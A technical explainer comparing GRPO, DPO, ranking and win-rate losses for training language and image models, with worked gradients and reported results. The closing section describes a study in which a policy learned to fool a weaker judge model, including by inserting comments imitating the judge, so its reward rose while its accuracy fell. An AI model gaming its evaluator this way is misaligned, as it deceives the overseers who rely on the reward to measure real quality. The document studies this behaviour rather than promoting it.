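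With only two responses, GRPO uses only the sign of the reward difference, even when the rewards are graded. Each reward lies half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. Rewards of 9 and 2 produce the same step as rewards of 9 and 8, as in DPO. Dr. GRPO would give advantages of ±3.5 in the first case and ±0.5 in the second.

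### How far the likeness to DPO goes

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is a form of DPO. They call a loss contrastive if its gradient makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, averaging over each kind separately. DPO uses one response of each kind per comparison, while GRPO uses however many of each the policy produces, but with right-or-wrong rewards its gradient has the same form. On this view, a larger group only makes the estimates of the two averages more precise, and even two responses can be enough.

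Wu and colleagues also use the contrast to explain why GRPO's gradient is less noisy. If a winner's gradient and a loser's gradient vary together, subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. When the loser's gradient is scaled by the best multiplier before subtraction, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two gradients. Wu and colleagues expect this correlation to be positive because the same model writes both responses to the same prompt. But GRPO samples responses independently, so for any one prompt the correlation is zero and their theorem's condition isn't met. Zhou and colleagues treat the group mean as an estimate of the expected reward, and their explanation doesn't need the gradients to be correlated.

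The claim about the form of the gradient holds for right-or-wrong rewards, the case Wu and colleagues analyse. But the DPO weight, β σ(u(l) − u(w)), shrinks as the winner's implicit score rises relative to the loser's, and GRPO's advantages do not shrink in this way. If A's implicit score rose from 1 to 9 and the same four responses were sampled again, A would still get an advantage of 1.67.

Fresh sampling weakens GRPO's updates as the policy improves, because wrong answers turn up less often and groups in which every answer is right have no effect. A program that kept training on the same four stored responses would instead keep lowering the probability of D at full strength, except where clipping or a KL penalty limited the update.

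Clipping only partly substitutes for saturation, because it measures how far a token's probability has moved since the current round began. The limit therefore resets every time the policy generates new responses. DPO's implicit score, by contrast, measures the change since the start of training.

The samples are often slightly out of date, because large training systems generate responses and update the policy at the same time. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the mean-centred update without assuming that the responses come from the current policy. For older samples, they recommend limiting how far each update moves the policy and deliberately choosing or reweighting the data.

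### How the division changes the weight of each prompt

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. With right-or-wrong rewards, one can derive the exact objective that this division creates.

Let p be the policy's pass rate on a prompt, that is, the total probability of its correct responses. The gradient of a correct response, ∇log π, is on average ∇p / p. The gradient of a wrong one is on average −∇p / (1 − p), because the probability of a wrong answer is 1 − p. The winners' average minus the losers' average is therefore, in expectation,

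∇p / p + ∇p / (1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

In a large group, q is close to p. Dr. GRPO multiplies this expression by p(1 − p), which leaves ∇p, so it climbs the pass rate itself. GRPO multiplies it by √(p(1 − p)), which leaves

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. On average over prompts, GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on this function, which is steepest near 0 and 1, instead of on the pass rate.

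Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove a more general result. Suppose a response's coefficient depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the others are. The expected update is then the gradient of some function of the pass rate. For the usual methods this function is increasing, and each method has its own. The table shows how much the objective for one prompt gains when its pass rate rises by ten percentage points, for large groups:

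| Rule | Objective | From 1% to 11% | From 45% to 55% | From 89% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | p | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Divide by the variance | log(p / (1 − p)) | 2.50 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Average over correct responses only | log p | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Under GRPO, ten points gained on a very hard or very easy problem count 2.4 times as much as ten points gained on a medium one. Fine-tuning only on correct responses favours hard problems much more strongly and gives little weight to easy ones. Dividing by the variance would give every mixed group the same factor, as in the first step of the all-pairs loss.

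The arcsine curve is a limit for large groups, and real groups reweight prompts less. The next table gives the weight on a small improvement in the pass rate, calculated from the exact formula:

| Pass rate | Groups of two | Groups of eight | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5% or 95% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 1% or 99% | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.1 |

With groups of eight, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time gets about 1.4 times the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with five times in the limit of large groups. Most groups for the harder problem contain no correct answer and have no effect, which offsets much of the extra weight. With groups of two, the reweighting disappears. Wu and colleagues show that if the pass rate is p, a correct response is paired with a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its expected advantage is 1 − p, while that of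 a wrong response is −p. Subtracting the true pass rate without dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages.

Many programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens the effect further. Davis and Recht show that the larger this constant is, the closer the objective comes to the plain pass rate.

The division also changes the overall size of the update, which is easy to confuse with the reweighting. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when one response in eight is correct, leaving out the division makes the advantages nearly three times smaller, and up to about ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. But leaving it out also halves the advantages in an evenly split group, and a higher learning rate would compensate for that halving. After this adjustment, the advantages in the group with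 one correct response in eight would still be 1.5 times smaller than with the division.

To see how much this matters on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, each with the pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts. They calculated what share of the total gradient would go to problems of different difficulty, treating each problem as a separate one-parameter policy:

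| Pass rate | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

These figures are for very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the extreme problems' share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it. The shift is therefore modest at the group sizes developers commonly use, and evenly split groups still produce the largest updates.

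The same simulation ran 6,000 of these one-parameter policies for 150 steps. Among the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, the average pass rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. Part of this gap may come from step size, since the division at least doubles every update at equal learning rates. The problems also shared no parameters, so progress on one could not affect another.

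In a real model the problems do share parameters, and the choice of objective determines which problems take priority when they conflict. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the curves to the plain pass rate, and expect the best choice to depend on the task. They also note that a model flexible enough to solve every problem would reach the same optimum under every objective, though the path to it during training might differ.

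## Learning from a full ranking of the responses

A ranking records that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, but not by how much. It therefore holds less information than the rewards GRPO uses, but more than a split into winners and losers.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The usual probability model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, the one behind the softmax loss. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best response in the group, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is its exp r divided by the sum of exp r over the responses still available. The probability of the order y₁, y₂, …, y_G is the product of these chances:

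exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + … + exp r(y_G)) × exp r(y₂) / (exp r(y₂) + … + exp r(y_G)) × …

The last factor is always 1, because only one response remains. With two responses, the product is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Rafailov and colleagues derive a ranking version of DPO from this model in an appendix, without testing it. As in pairwise DPO, the reward equals u(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Writing that term as β log Z gives

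exp r(y) = Z^β × exp u(y)

Within each stage, the numerator and every term of the denominator contain the same factor Z^β, so it cancels. The loss is then

−sum over stages k of log(exp u(y_k) / (exp u(y_k) + … + exp u(y_G)))

Any other constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels in the same way. A ranking therefore can't show whether the group as a whole is good or bad.

### The loss on the four responses

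For the order A, B, C, D and implicit scores of 1, −1, 0 and −2, the stages are:

| Choice | Modelled chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A from A, B, C and D | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| B from B, C and D | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| C from C and D | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The total is 1.97, and placing B second accounts for 71% of it, because the policy still scores C above B.

Each stage pushes up the response that the judge picked and pushes down all the available responses in proportion to their modelled chances of being picked. With β = 1, the coefficients are 0.36 for A, 0.67 for B, −0.78 for C and −0.24 for D. Most of the training step acts to reverse the order of B and C, whose rewards differ by one point.

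At the start of training, when all the scores are zero, the coefficients are 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The bottom response has the largest coefficient in magnitude because it loses at every stage, while the top response takes part in only one. An all-pairs loss summed over the same six comparisons would start with symmetric coefficients of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

A developer can also stop after any stage. Keeping only the first stage gives a loss of −log 0.64 = 0.44, which is the softmax loss with A as the single winner. B's coefficient then changes from 0.67 to −0.09, because B is now one of the losers.

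*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-stage loss to train models to follow instructions with several requirements. Each instruction has one response that meets every requirement and several that leave out or reverse a subjective one, such as an encouraging tone. The faulty responses have no natural order, so there is no ranking among them for later stages to teach. Hong and colleagues justify using many losers by noting that the loss is equivalent to InfoNCE, a contrastive-learning loss that gives a bound on mutual information, which tightens as losers are added. But the bound assumes randomly drawn losers, and theirs are deliberately flawed answers to nearly the same instruction.

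### LiPO's weighted pairs

In 2024, *LiPO* made the first broad comparison of ranking losses for language models. It treats ranking DPO as the same method as the existing Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), since both minimise the Plackett-Luce loss. Its main objection to that loss is that only the order of the quality labels matters, so labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 have the same effect as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

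LiPO's own method goes back to pairs. It applies the DPO loss to every pair with different labels and multiplies each term by

|gain of i − gain of j| × |1 / log(1 + position of i) − 1 / log(1 + position of j)|

The gain is 2^label − 1, where the label is a response's average chance of winning against the group. The position is the response's current rank by the policy's implicit scores. The product is how much swapping the two responses would change DCG, a standard measure of search-result quality that gives the top positions the most weight.

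To apply this to the example, suppose that the labels come from Bradley-Terry chances based on the four rewards. The shares of the total push are then:

| Pair | All pairs equal | With LiPO's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8% | 20% |
| A over C | 17% | 46% |
| A over D | 3% | 15% |
| B over C | 47% | 12% |
| B over D | 17% | 4% |
| C over D | 8% | 3% |

Pairs that include A now provide 81% of the push, almost the same share as under mean-centring, and B's coefficient becomes slightly negative. LiPO needs a full set of labels, but in this group it uses them mainly to separate the best response from the others.

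The experiments used eight responses per prompt, ranked by an 11-billion-parameter model, to train a policy with 770 million parameters. A judge model compared the results with reference texts:

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The confidence intervals are about one point either way, so the Plackett-Luce loss did no better than treating the ranking as unconnected pairs. LiPO was also the only loss that improved steadily with longer lists. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, it beat all-pairs by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue. Human raters chose its summaries 40% of the time, against 19% for all-pairs and 16% for Plackett-Luce. Another test, on human rankings, put the three methods in the same order, but it used only 155 prompts and the methods differed by only a few answers.

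Later methods mostly still learn from more than one pair of responses, but differ in how they handle ties, model choices, or respond to errors.

### Ties and partial orders

Plackett-Luce needs a strict order, which many groups don't have. If three of eight maths answers are right and five are wrong, 15 of the 28 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. The other 13 pairs are ties, so a strict ranking orders them arbitrarily.

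*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) proposes GraphDPO, which represents the known preferences as a directed graph. Each response is a node, and an arrow runs from one response to another only if the first is better. A response's loss is the negative log of its probability of being picked from a set that contains only itself and the responses it beats. The group's loss is the average of these losses over the responses that beat at least one other. If the responses are strictly ordered, this equals the Plackett-Luce loss up to a constant factor. Tied responses have no arrow between them, so neither appears in the other's set.

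If a judge considers B and C equal, the ranking loss no longer includes the comparison between them, which had dominated it. B then has to beat only D. Its coefficient before averaging falls from 0.67 to 0.18, and C's goes from −0.78 to −0.12.

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight fresh responses per prompt. The table shows accuracy on two maths benchmarks and the pass rate on APPS, a programming benchmark, without the reference solutions that GraphDPO can optionally add:

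| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

In the maths experiments, an answer is either right or wrong, so every graph has at most two layers, and GraphDPO's ranking term becomes the softmax loss between each correct answer and the pooled incorrect ones. These results are therefore not evidence that longer rankings help. GraphDPO's lead over PRO does suggest that imposing an arbitrary order on tied answers is harmful.

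Only APPS has deeper graphs, because programs can pass some of their tests and fail others. Programs that pass the same number of tests share a layer, even if they pass different ones. With the starting model, only 18% of 400 sampled prompts produced three or more layers. Liu and colleagues credit the depth of the graph for the gains, because the improvement over the starting model was 17 points on prompts labelled as having two layers, 26 on those with three, and 36 on those with four or more. But by their counts, roughly 210 of the 329 prompts in the two-layer category must have had a single layer. A model has less chance to improve on a problem it always fails or always solves, whatever the loss. The breakdown also covers only GraphDPO, so another method might show the same pattern.

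### Other models of choice

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, generalise ranking DPO to other models of how people choose, and call the result Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). In one large family of these models, a judge perceives each response's quality with some random error and picks the response that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the model is Plackett-Luce. Other error distributions give other models.

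RCPO's most successful version uses a Mallows model, which assumes one underlying order of the responses. The model multiplies a response's chance of being picked by a constant φ below 1 for each available response ranked above it. With φ = 0.5, the chances in a group of four are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, regardless of the gaps in quality, because the model uses only positions.

In the simplest case, with one winner, the training loss counts the losers that the policy scores above the winner. A count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace it with a sum of σ(u(l) − u(w)) over the losers. They also give more weight to prompts with more consistent preferences. Apart from that weight, the push from a pair is σ(gap)(1 − σ(gap)), which is largest when the two scores are equal and shrinks as the gap grows in either direction. For B over C, the push is 0.20, compared with 0.73 in DPO. If the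 policy scored C five points above B, it would be 0.007, compared with 0.993 in DPO. A label that the policy strongly contradicts therefore has little effect, whether the label is right or wrong.

The main experiments trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to rank up to five sampled responses. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates with and without the adjustment for length, and the Arena-Hard score:

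| Training | Adjusted | Unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, one pair | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows, top three | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| Mallows, full order | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

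Before adjusting for answer length, switching from DPO to the Mallows loss on single pairs gained 8.5 points, and ranking the top two of five responses gained another 4.3. The choice of loss mattered more than the extra ranking information. After the adjustment, the best version led DPO by less than a point, so longer answers may explain much of the improvement. Plackett-Luce clearly beat the all-pairs loss when both used the same top-two information, which conflicts with *LiPO*, where the two losses nearly tied.

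### Separating high ranks from low ranks

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) builds two distributions from each ranking, one weighted towards high ranks and one towards low ranks. Its method, f-RPO, trains the implicit score to distinguish between them. The loss estimates an f-divergence, one of a family of measures, including the KL divergence, of how much two distributions differ.

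For a group of four, the net weights are 0.50 for A, 0.25 for B, −0.11 for C and −0.64 for D. In the version based on total variation, a response's coefficient is half its net weight times σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). This coefficient depends on the response's own rank and score but not on the scores of the other responses, so C gets the same small downward push whether the policy scores it above or below B.

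Haldar and colleagues prove that the best solution never reverses the true order, but their guarantee allows ties, which matter for total variation. If training continued indefinitely on one stored group, A and B would rise without limit, while C and D would fall without limit. The method therefore resembles a top-half split that gives more weight to the extreme ranks.

In the experiments, five different models wrote the responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The table shows how often the trained model beat its own starting version on AlpacaEval's instructions:

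| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 57% | 51% | 69% | 49% |
| Mallows | 59% | 62% | 83% | 51% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81% | 66% | 95% | 55% |

The same paper compares Plackett-Luce with pairwise DPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rank correlation between the model's likelihoods and the reward order was 0.03 before training, 0.10 after pairwise DPO and 0.11 after Plackett-Luce. Both runs had the same number of steps, but a ranking of five responses contains ten pairs, so the pairwise run probably used fewer comparisons. Plackett-Luce's small advantage may therefore reflect the extra data.

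### Wrong rankings

All of these losses trust the order they receive. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, instead allow for a probability ρ that the order is wrong in the most damaging way. Their loss is

(1 − ρ) × loss for the observed order + ρ × loss for the worst possible order

A group of eight responses has 40,320 possible orders, but sorting is enough to find the worst one. Under Plackett-Luce, it is always the order that ranks the responses from lowest implicit score to highest.

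In the running example, the worst order is D, B, C, A, with a loss of 7.16. At ρ = 0.05, the total loss rises from 1.97 to 2.23, and A's coefficient drops from 0.36 to 0.24. The correction pulls high scores down and low scores up in every group, whether or not the ranking contains errors. This stops the policy from becoming too confident in any order.

To test it, Wu and colleagues corrupted UltraFeedback's four-way rankings during training and then measured agreement with unaltered ones. Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random orders. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were:

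| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| False winner in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| False winner in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The correction slightly worsens results when the rankings are good. It helps noticeably only when every ranking has a false winner, and no method learned much in that case. At ρ = 0.10, it did worse than plain Plackett-Luce on all four kinds of data.

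When a reward model ranked fresh samples, increasing the group from two responses to four did not consistently improve results without the correction. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answer over the dataset's preferred one 25.0% of the time with two responses and 23.8% with four. With the correction (ρ = 0.05), the rates were 27.7% and 28.9%, so most of the improvement came from the correction rather than the larger group.

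### How much the middle of the order adds

A full ranking keeps comparisons that a two-way split can drop, such as B over C, but the order in the middle of a group is the hardest to judge. Tang and Feng found that ranking all five responses did no better than ranking the top two or three, and suggest that the lower places are harder to distinguish and add noise. In the corruption test, swapping the two closest neighbours in every ranking lowered τ by only 0.04 for Plackett-Luce, so the model probably learns little from these comparisons even when they are correct. Haldar and colleagues keep only rankings whose neighbouring rewards are far enough apart, so their results don't show how the losses handle responses with similar rewards.

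Full rankings have one clear advantage when judges disagree systematically. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider two equally common types of judge, one that ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another that ranks them B, A, D, C. Comparisons of two or three responses would look the same if the types instead ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the judges who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. More generally, rankings of m responses can't always identify a mixture of k Plackett-Luce models when m is at most 2k − 1. This advantage matters only to a developer who fits several models, because a single ranking loss blends the two types into one order.

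### Near-duplicate responses

Plackett-Luce also assumes that adding a response to a group leaves the relative odds of picking the others unchanged. If a judge is three times as likely to pick A as C, that ratio must hold whatever else is in the group. This assumption, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails when the group contains near-duplicates.

Suppose judges prefer A to C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If we add A′, a copy of A with one comma moved, Plackett-Luce predicts that A and A′ will each come first 42% of the time and C 16%. But the copy gives nobody a reason to like C less, so the 27% who preferred C will still put it first, and the others will divide between A and A′.

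Fitting the model to such judgements distorts the scores. Suppose that A and A′ always sit next to each other in the rankings, in random order. The chance that A beats C, according to each fitted loss, is then:

| Loss | A beats C |
|---|---|
| True rate | 73% |
| All pairs | 73% |
| First choice only | 58% |
| Full ranking | 79% |

With only the first choice, A looks weaker because its supporters split their first choices between A and A′. With the full ranking, A looks too strong, because whenever one copy comes first, the other beats C at the next stage. The loss counts this second win as new evidence against C, although it reflects the same judgement. The all-pairs loss gives the right answer because it models only choices between two responses.

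Groups sampled from one policy can easily contain near-duplicates, especially once training has concentrated the policy's probability on a few answers. The simplest remedy is to remove them before ranking. Tang and Feng also mention nested logit, though they did not train a language model with it. Nested logit is a choice model with correlated errors, so it can represent a judge who likes or dislikes two near-duplicates together.

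## Replacing reward scores with ranks or win rates

Reinforcement learning can also be made to ignore the distances between rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's sampling and its clipped objective but compute the advantages from ranks alone. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, sorts a group by reward, gives the best response an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly in between. The response in place k gets

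2 − 4(k − 1) / (G − 1)

For the four example responses, this gives:

| Response | Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| B | 4 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | −0.56 | −0.67 |
| D | 2 | −0.93 | −2.00 |

Unlike GRPO, GOPO pushes B up, because B is second of four, however far ahead A is.

The same numbers follow from win rates. Without ties, the response in place k beats G − k of the other G − 1 responses, so its win rate is w = (G − k) / (G − 1). Since G − k = (G − 1) − (k − 1),

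4w − 2 = 4 − 4(k − 1) / (G − 1) − 2 = 2 − 4(k − 1) / (G − 1)

which is the GOPO advantage. Every pair in the group therefore contributes equally. B over C supplies a sixth of the total push, compared with 5% under mean-centring, where the reward gap sets the weight. The advantages are also in the same proportions as the first step of an all-pairs loss on the full ranking. That loss then shifts its weight to the pairs the policy still has in the wrong order, whereas GOPO keeps all the weights equal.

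### Order and distance

Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn from choices between two responses, so they rank responses more accurately than they measure how good each one is. GOPO therefore discards the distances between scores, which GRPO uses.

The Bradley-Terry loss gives these distances a meaning, because each gap corresponds to a particular chance of winning. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) object in *From Absolute to Relative* that the loss always falls as the gap grows, so training drives the scores apart without limit. That is true for a pair whose recorded verdicts all agree, but if people choose one response 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. And if training stretched every gap by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the stretch, so distances mislead GRPO only when their relative sizes are wrong.

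Ranks also have a drawback, because the order of two responses is least certain when their scores are close. If the example rewards were Bradley-Terry scores, a judge would prefer C to B 27% of the time and D to A less than 0.1% of the time, but GOPO gives both pairs the same weight.

The evidence is better for asking a judge to compare responses in the first place. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judge models assessed descriptions of simulated landings, either by scoring each one or by comparing them. Both judges were more accurate when comparing. The stronger judge was 1.4 points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. Its scores bunched at 0 and 9, so half of the pairs built from them were ties, while its rankings tied only 2.7% of the time. GOPO doesn't get this benefit because it sorts scores that a reward model assigned to each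 response separately, and sorting can't distinguish equal scores or correct a wrong order.

### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with both methods, using the same learning rate and eight responses to each of 128 prompts per step. One task was summarising forum posts and another was general chat. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers on five criteria and chose the winner by majority vote. The table averages GOPO's win rate over all the reported checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, and gives the last checkpoint separately:

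| Model | Summaries, average | Summaries, last | Chat, average | Chat, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO is ahead everywhere, though by little in several cells. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps.

The two methods take steps of different sizes, however. The average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO and 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)) in GOPO, which is 1.71 for groups of eight, so a typical GOPO advantage is 31% larger. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio and report that GOPO's KL divergence from the reference policy grows faster. An optimiser such as AdamW would largely cancel a constant factor in the whole gradient, but the KL penalty doesn't grow with the advantages, so it is effectively about a quarter weaker in GOPO. When the judge compares the two policies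 after an equal number of steps, GOPO's has therefore moved further.

When GOPO first matched GRPO's best validation reward, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's answers to those of the final GRPO policy only 50% to 53% of the time. If ranks helped mainly by removing errors in the gaps between the reward model's scores, GOPO's answers should have been clearly better at the same reward. Instead, GOPO seems to increase the same reward faster.

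Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 would remove the difference in scale. The result would be ordinary GRPO with win rates as the rewards, which two other methods use.

### Ranks added to correctness

One of them is Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), the method of Niu and colleagues. Its pure version replaces the reward with (G − k) / (G − 1), which is the win rate. Its hybrid version, for problems with a checkable answer, keeps the reward of 1 or 0 and adds a small bonus for rank:

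correctness + 0.1 × tanh(G / k − 1)

In a group of eight, the bonus is 0.10 for first place, 0.08 for fourth and zero for last. It is mainly meant to provide a training signal when every response in a group is right or every response is wrong. In one of the paper's GRPO runs, fewer than 40% of prompts still produced both right and wrong responses late in training.

A model reads four responses together and ranks them. The training program then moves correct responses ahead of wrong ones, and shorter correct responses ahead of longer ones, in steps of 2,048 tokens. A final rule keeps the advantage of a correct response from falling below −0.001 and that of a wrong response from rising above 0.001.

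The table shows average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle, for two models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason:

| Method | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, logic | 8B, maths | 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4% | 24.8% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

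A control experiment by Niu and colleagues casts doubt on how much the ranking itself contributes. They kept correct responses ahead of wrong ones but shuffled the order among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled ranks and 38.0% with the real ones, so the shuffled ranks produced about 70% of the gain over GRPO.

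They credit the rule that correct responses outrank wrong ones, but GRPO's rewards already make that distinction. The limit on the advantages is a more likely cause. In a group of eight correct responses, the hybrid rewards standardise to values from 1.12 down to −1.58, and the limit then removes nearly all of the negative ones. The update therefore makes four correct responses more probable and lowers the probability of almost none. In an all-wrong group, it makes four responses less probable and raises almost none. Both updates raise the pass rate on average, even if the order is random. In mixed groups of eight, the hybrid version never reaches the limit, because a bonus of at most 0.1 can't lift a wrong response above the group mean or leave a correct one below it.

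If the gain comes from unanimous groups, it should shrink as groups grow, because larger groups are less often unanimous. In a separate test on maths problems, RLRR scored 0.4 points higher than GRPO with groups of four and 1.0 points higher with groups of eight, and the two tied at 55.4% with groups of sixteen.

Writing tasks have no correct answer to check against, so Niu and colleagues used ranks alone as the reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on WritingBench, where a critic model grades the texts. Converting one reward model's scores to ranks raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6, and converting another's raised it from 73.1 to 74.7. Replacing the reward model with their own ranking model raised it to 81.3, so changing the model that compared the responses had several times the effect of converting scores to ranks.

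### Win rates from a pairwise judge

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) applies win rates to image generation. The policy generates eight images for each prompt, and a judge model compares every pair. Each image's win rate then replaces its reward in GRPO, including in the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

Wang and colleagues started from a problem with training on scores. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, the images became garishly oversaturated after about 160 steps. They attribute this to what they call an illusory advantage. Images generated from the same prompt often get nearly equal scores, so the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, which the researchers say avoids the problem.

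The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the wider spread of the win rates. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 have a standard deviation of 0.0071, which gives standardised advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If a tie counts as half a win, the corresponding win rates are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.354, but the standardised advantages are the same. Standardised advantages always have an average square of 1, however widely the original values are spread.

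Win rates can enlarge trivial gaps between scores. With scores of 0.81, 0.801, 0.80 and 0.40, standardising gives the first three responses nearly equal advantages of about 0.6. Using win rates instead gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. Choi and colleagues present this effect as a strength of GOPO, arguing that small differences in order can still be reliable. But if a reward model slightly favours dark images, the darkest of several otherwise equal images wins every comparison.

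Wang and colleagues also ran a control that separates the win rates from the new judge. They took the scores of the reward model that had produced the dark images, UnifiedReward, and converted them to win rates. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, and GenEval both measure how well images match their prompts:

| Rewards used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
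| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The conversion accounts for 12% of the improvement over score training on UniGenBench and 26% on GenEval. The rest came with the pairwise judge, a different model that writes out its reasoning and is given both images at once. But the conversion noticeably reduced the drift towards dark images, so it seems to have a benefit that the illusory advantage doesn't explain.

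One possible explanation is that win rates limit the influence of outlying rewards. In a group of eight, an image with an exceptional score can have a standardised advantage of up to 2.65, but at most 1.53 if the scores are converted to win rates and there are no ties. If unusually dark images sometimes got unusually high scores, win rates would reinforce them less. Win rates may also be easier to optimise. The policy trained on win rates ended with a higher average UnifiedReward score (3.20) than the policy trained on the scores themselves (3.14). GOPO also raised the reward faster than GRPO did.

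In another test, Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random flips mostly cancel over many groups, so this test doesn't measure the effect of a judge's consistent errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### A judge that the policy exploits faster

An experiment with maths problems suggests the opposite. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no access to the right answers. In the ordinary setup, the judge read one solution and decided whether it was correct. The policy learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own, and accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

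In a paper mainly about adding an opponent that criticises the solution, Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise judging. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which got a reward of 1, while the other got 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less easily persuaded by a wrong one. Instead, the policy exploited the judge faster than it did with single solutions. They concluded that the pairwise reward trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but that those preferences depended on more than correctness.

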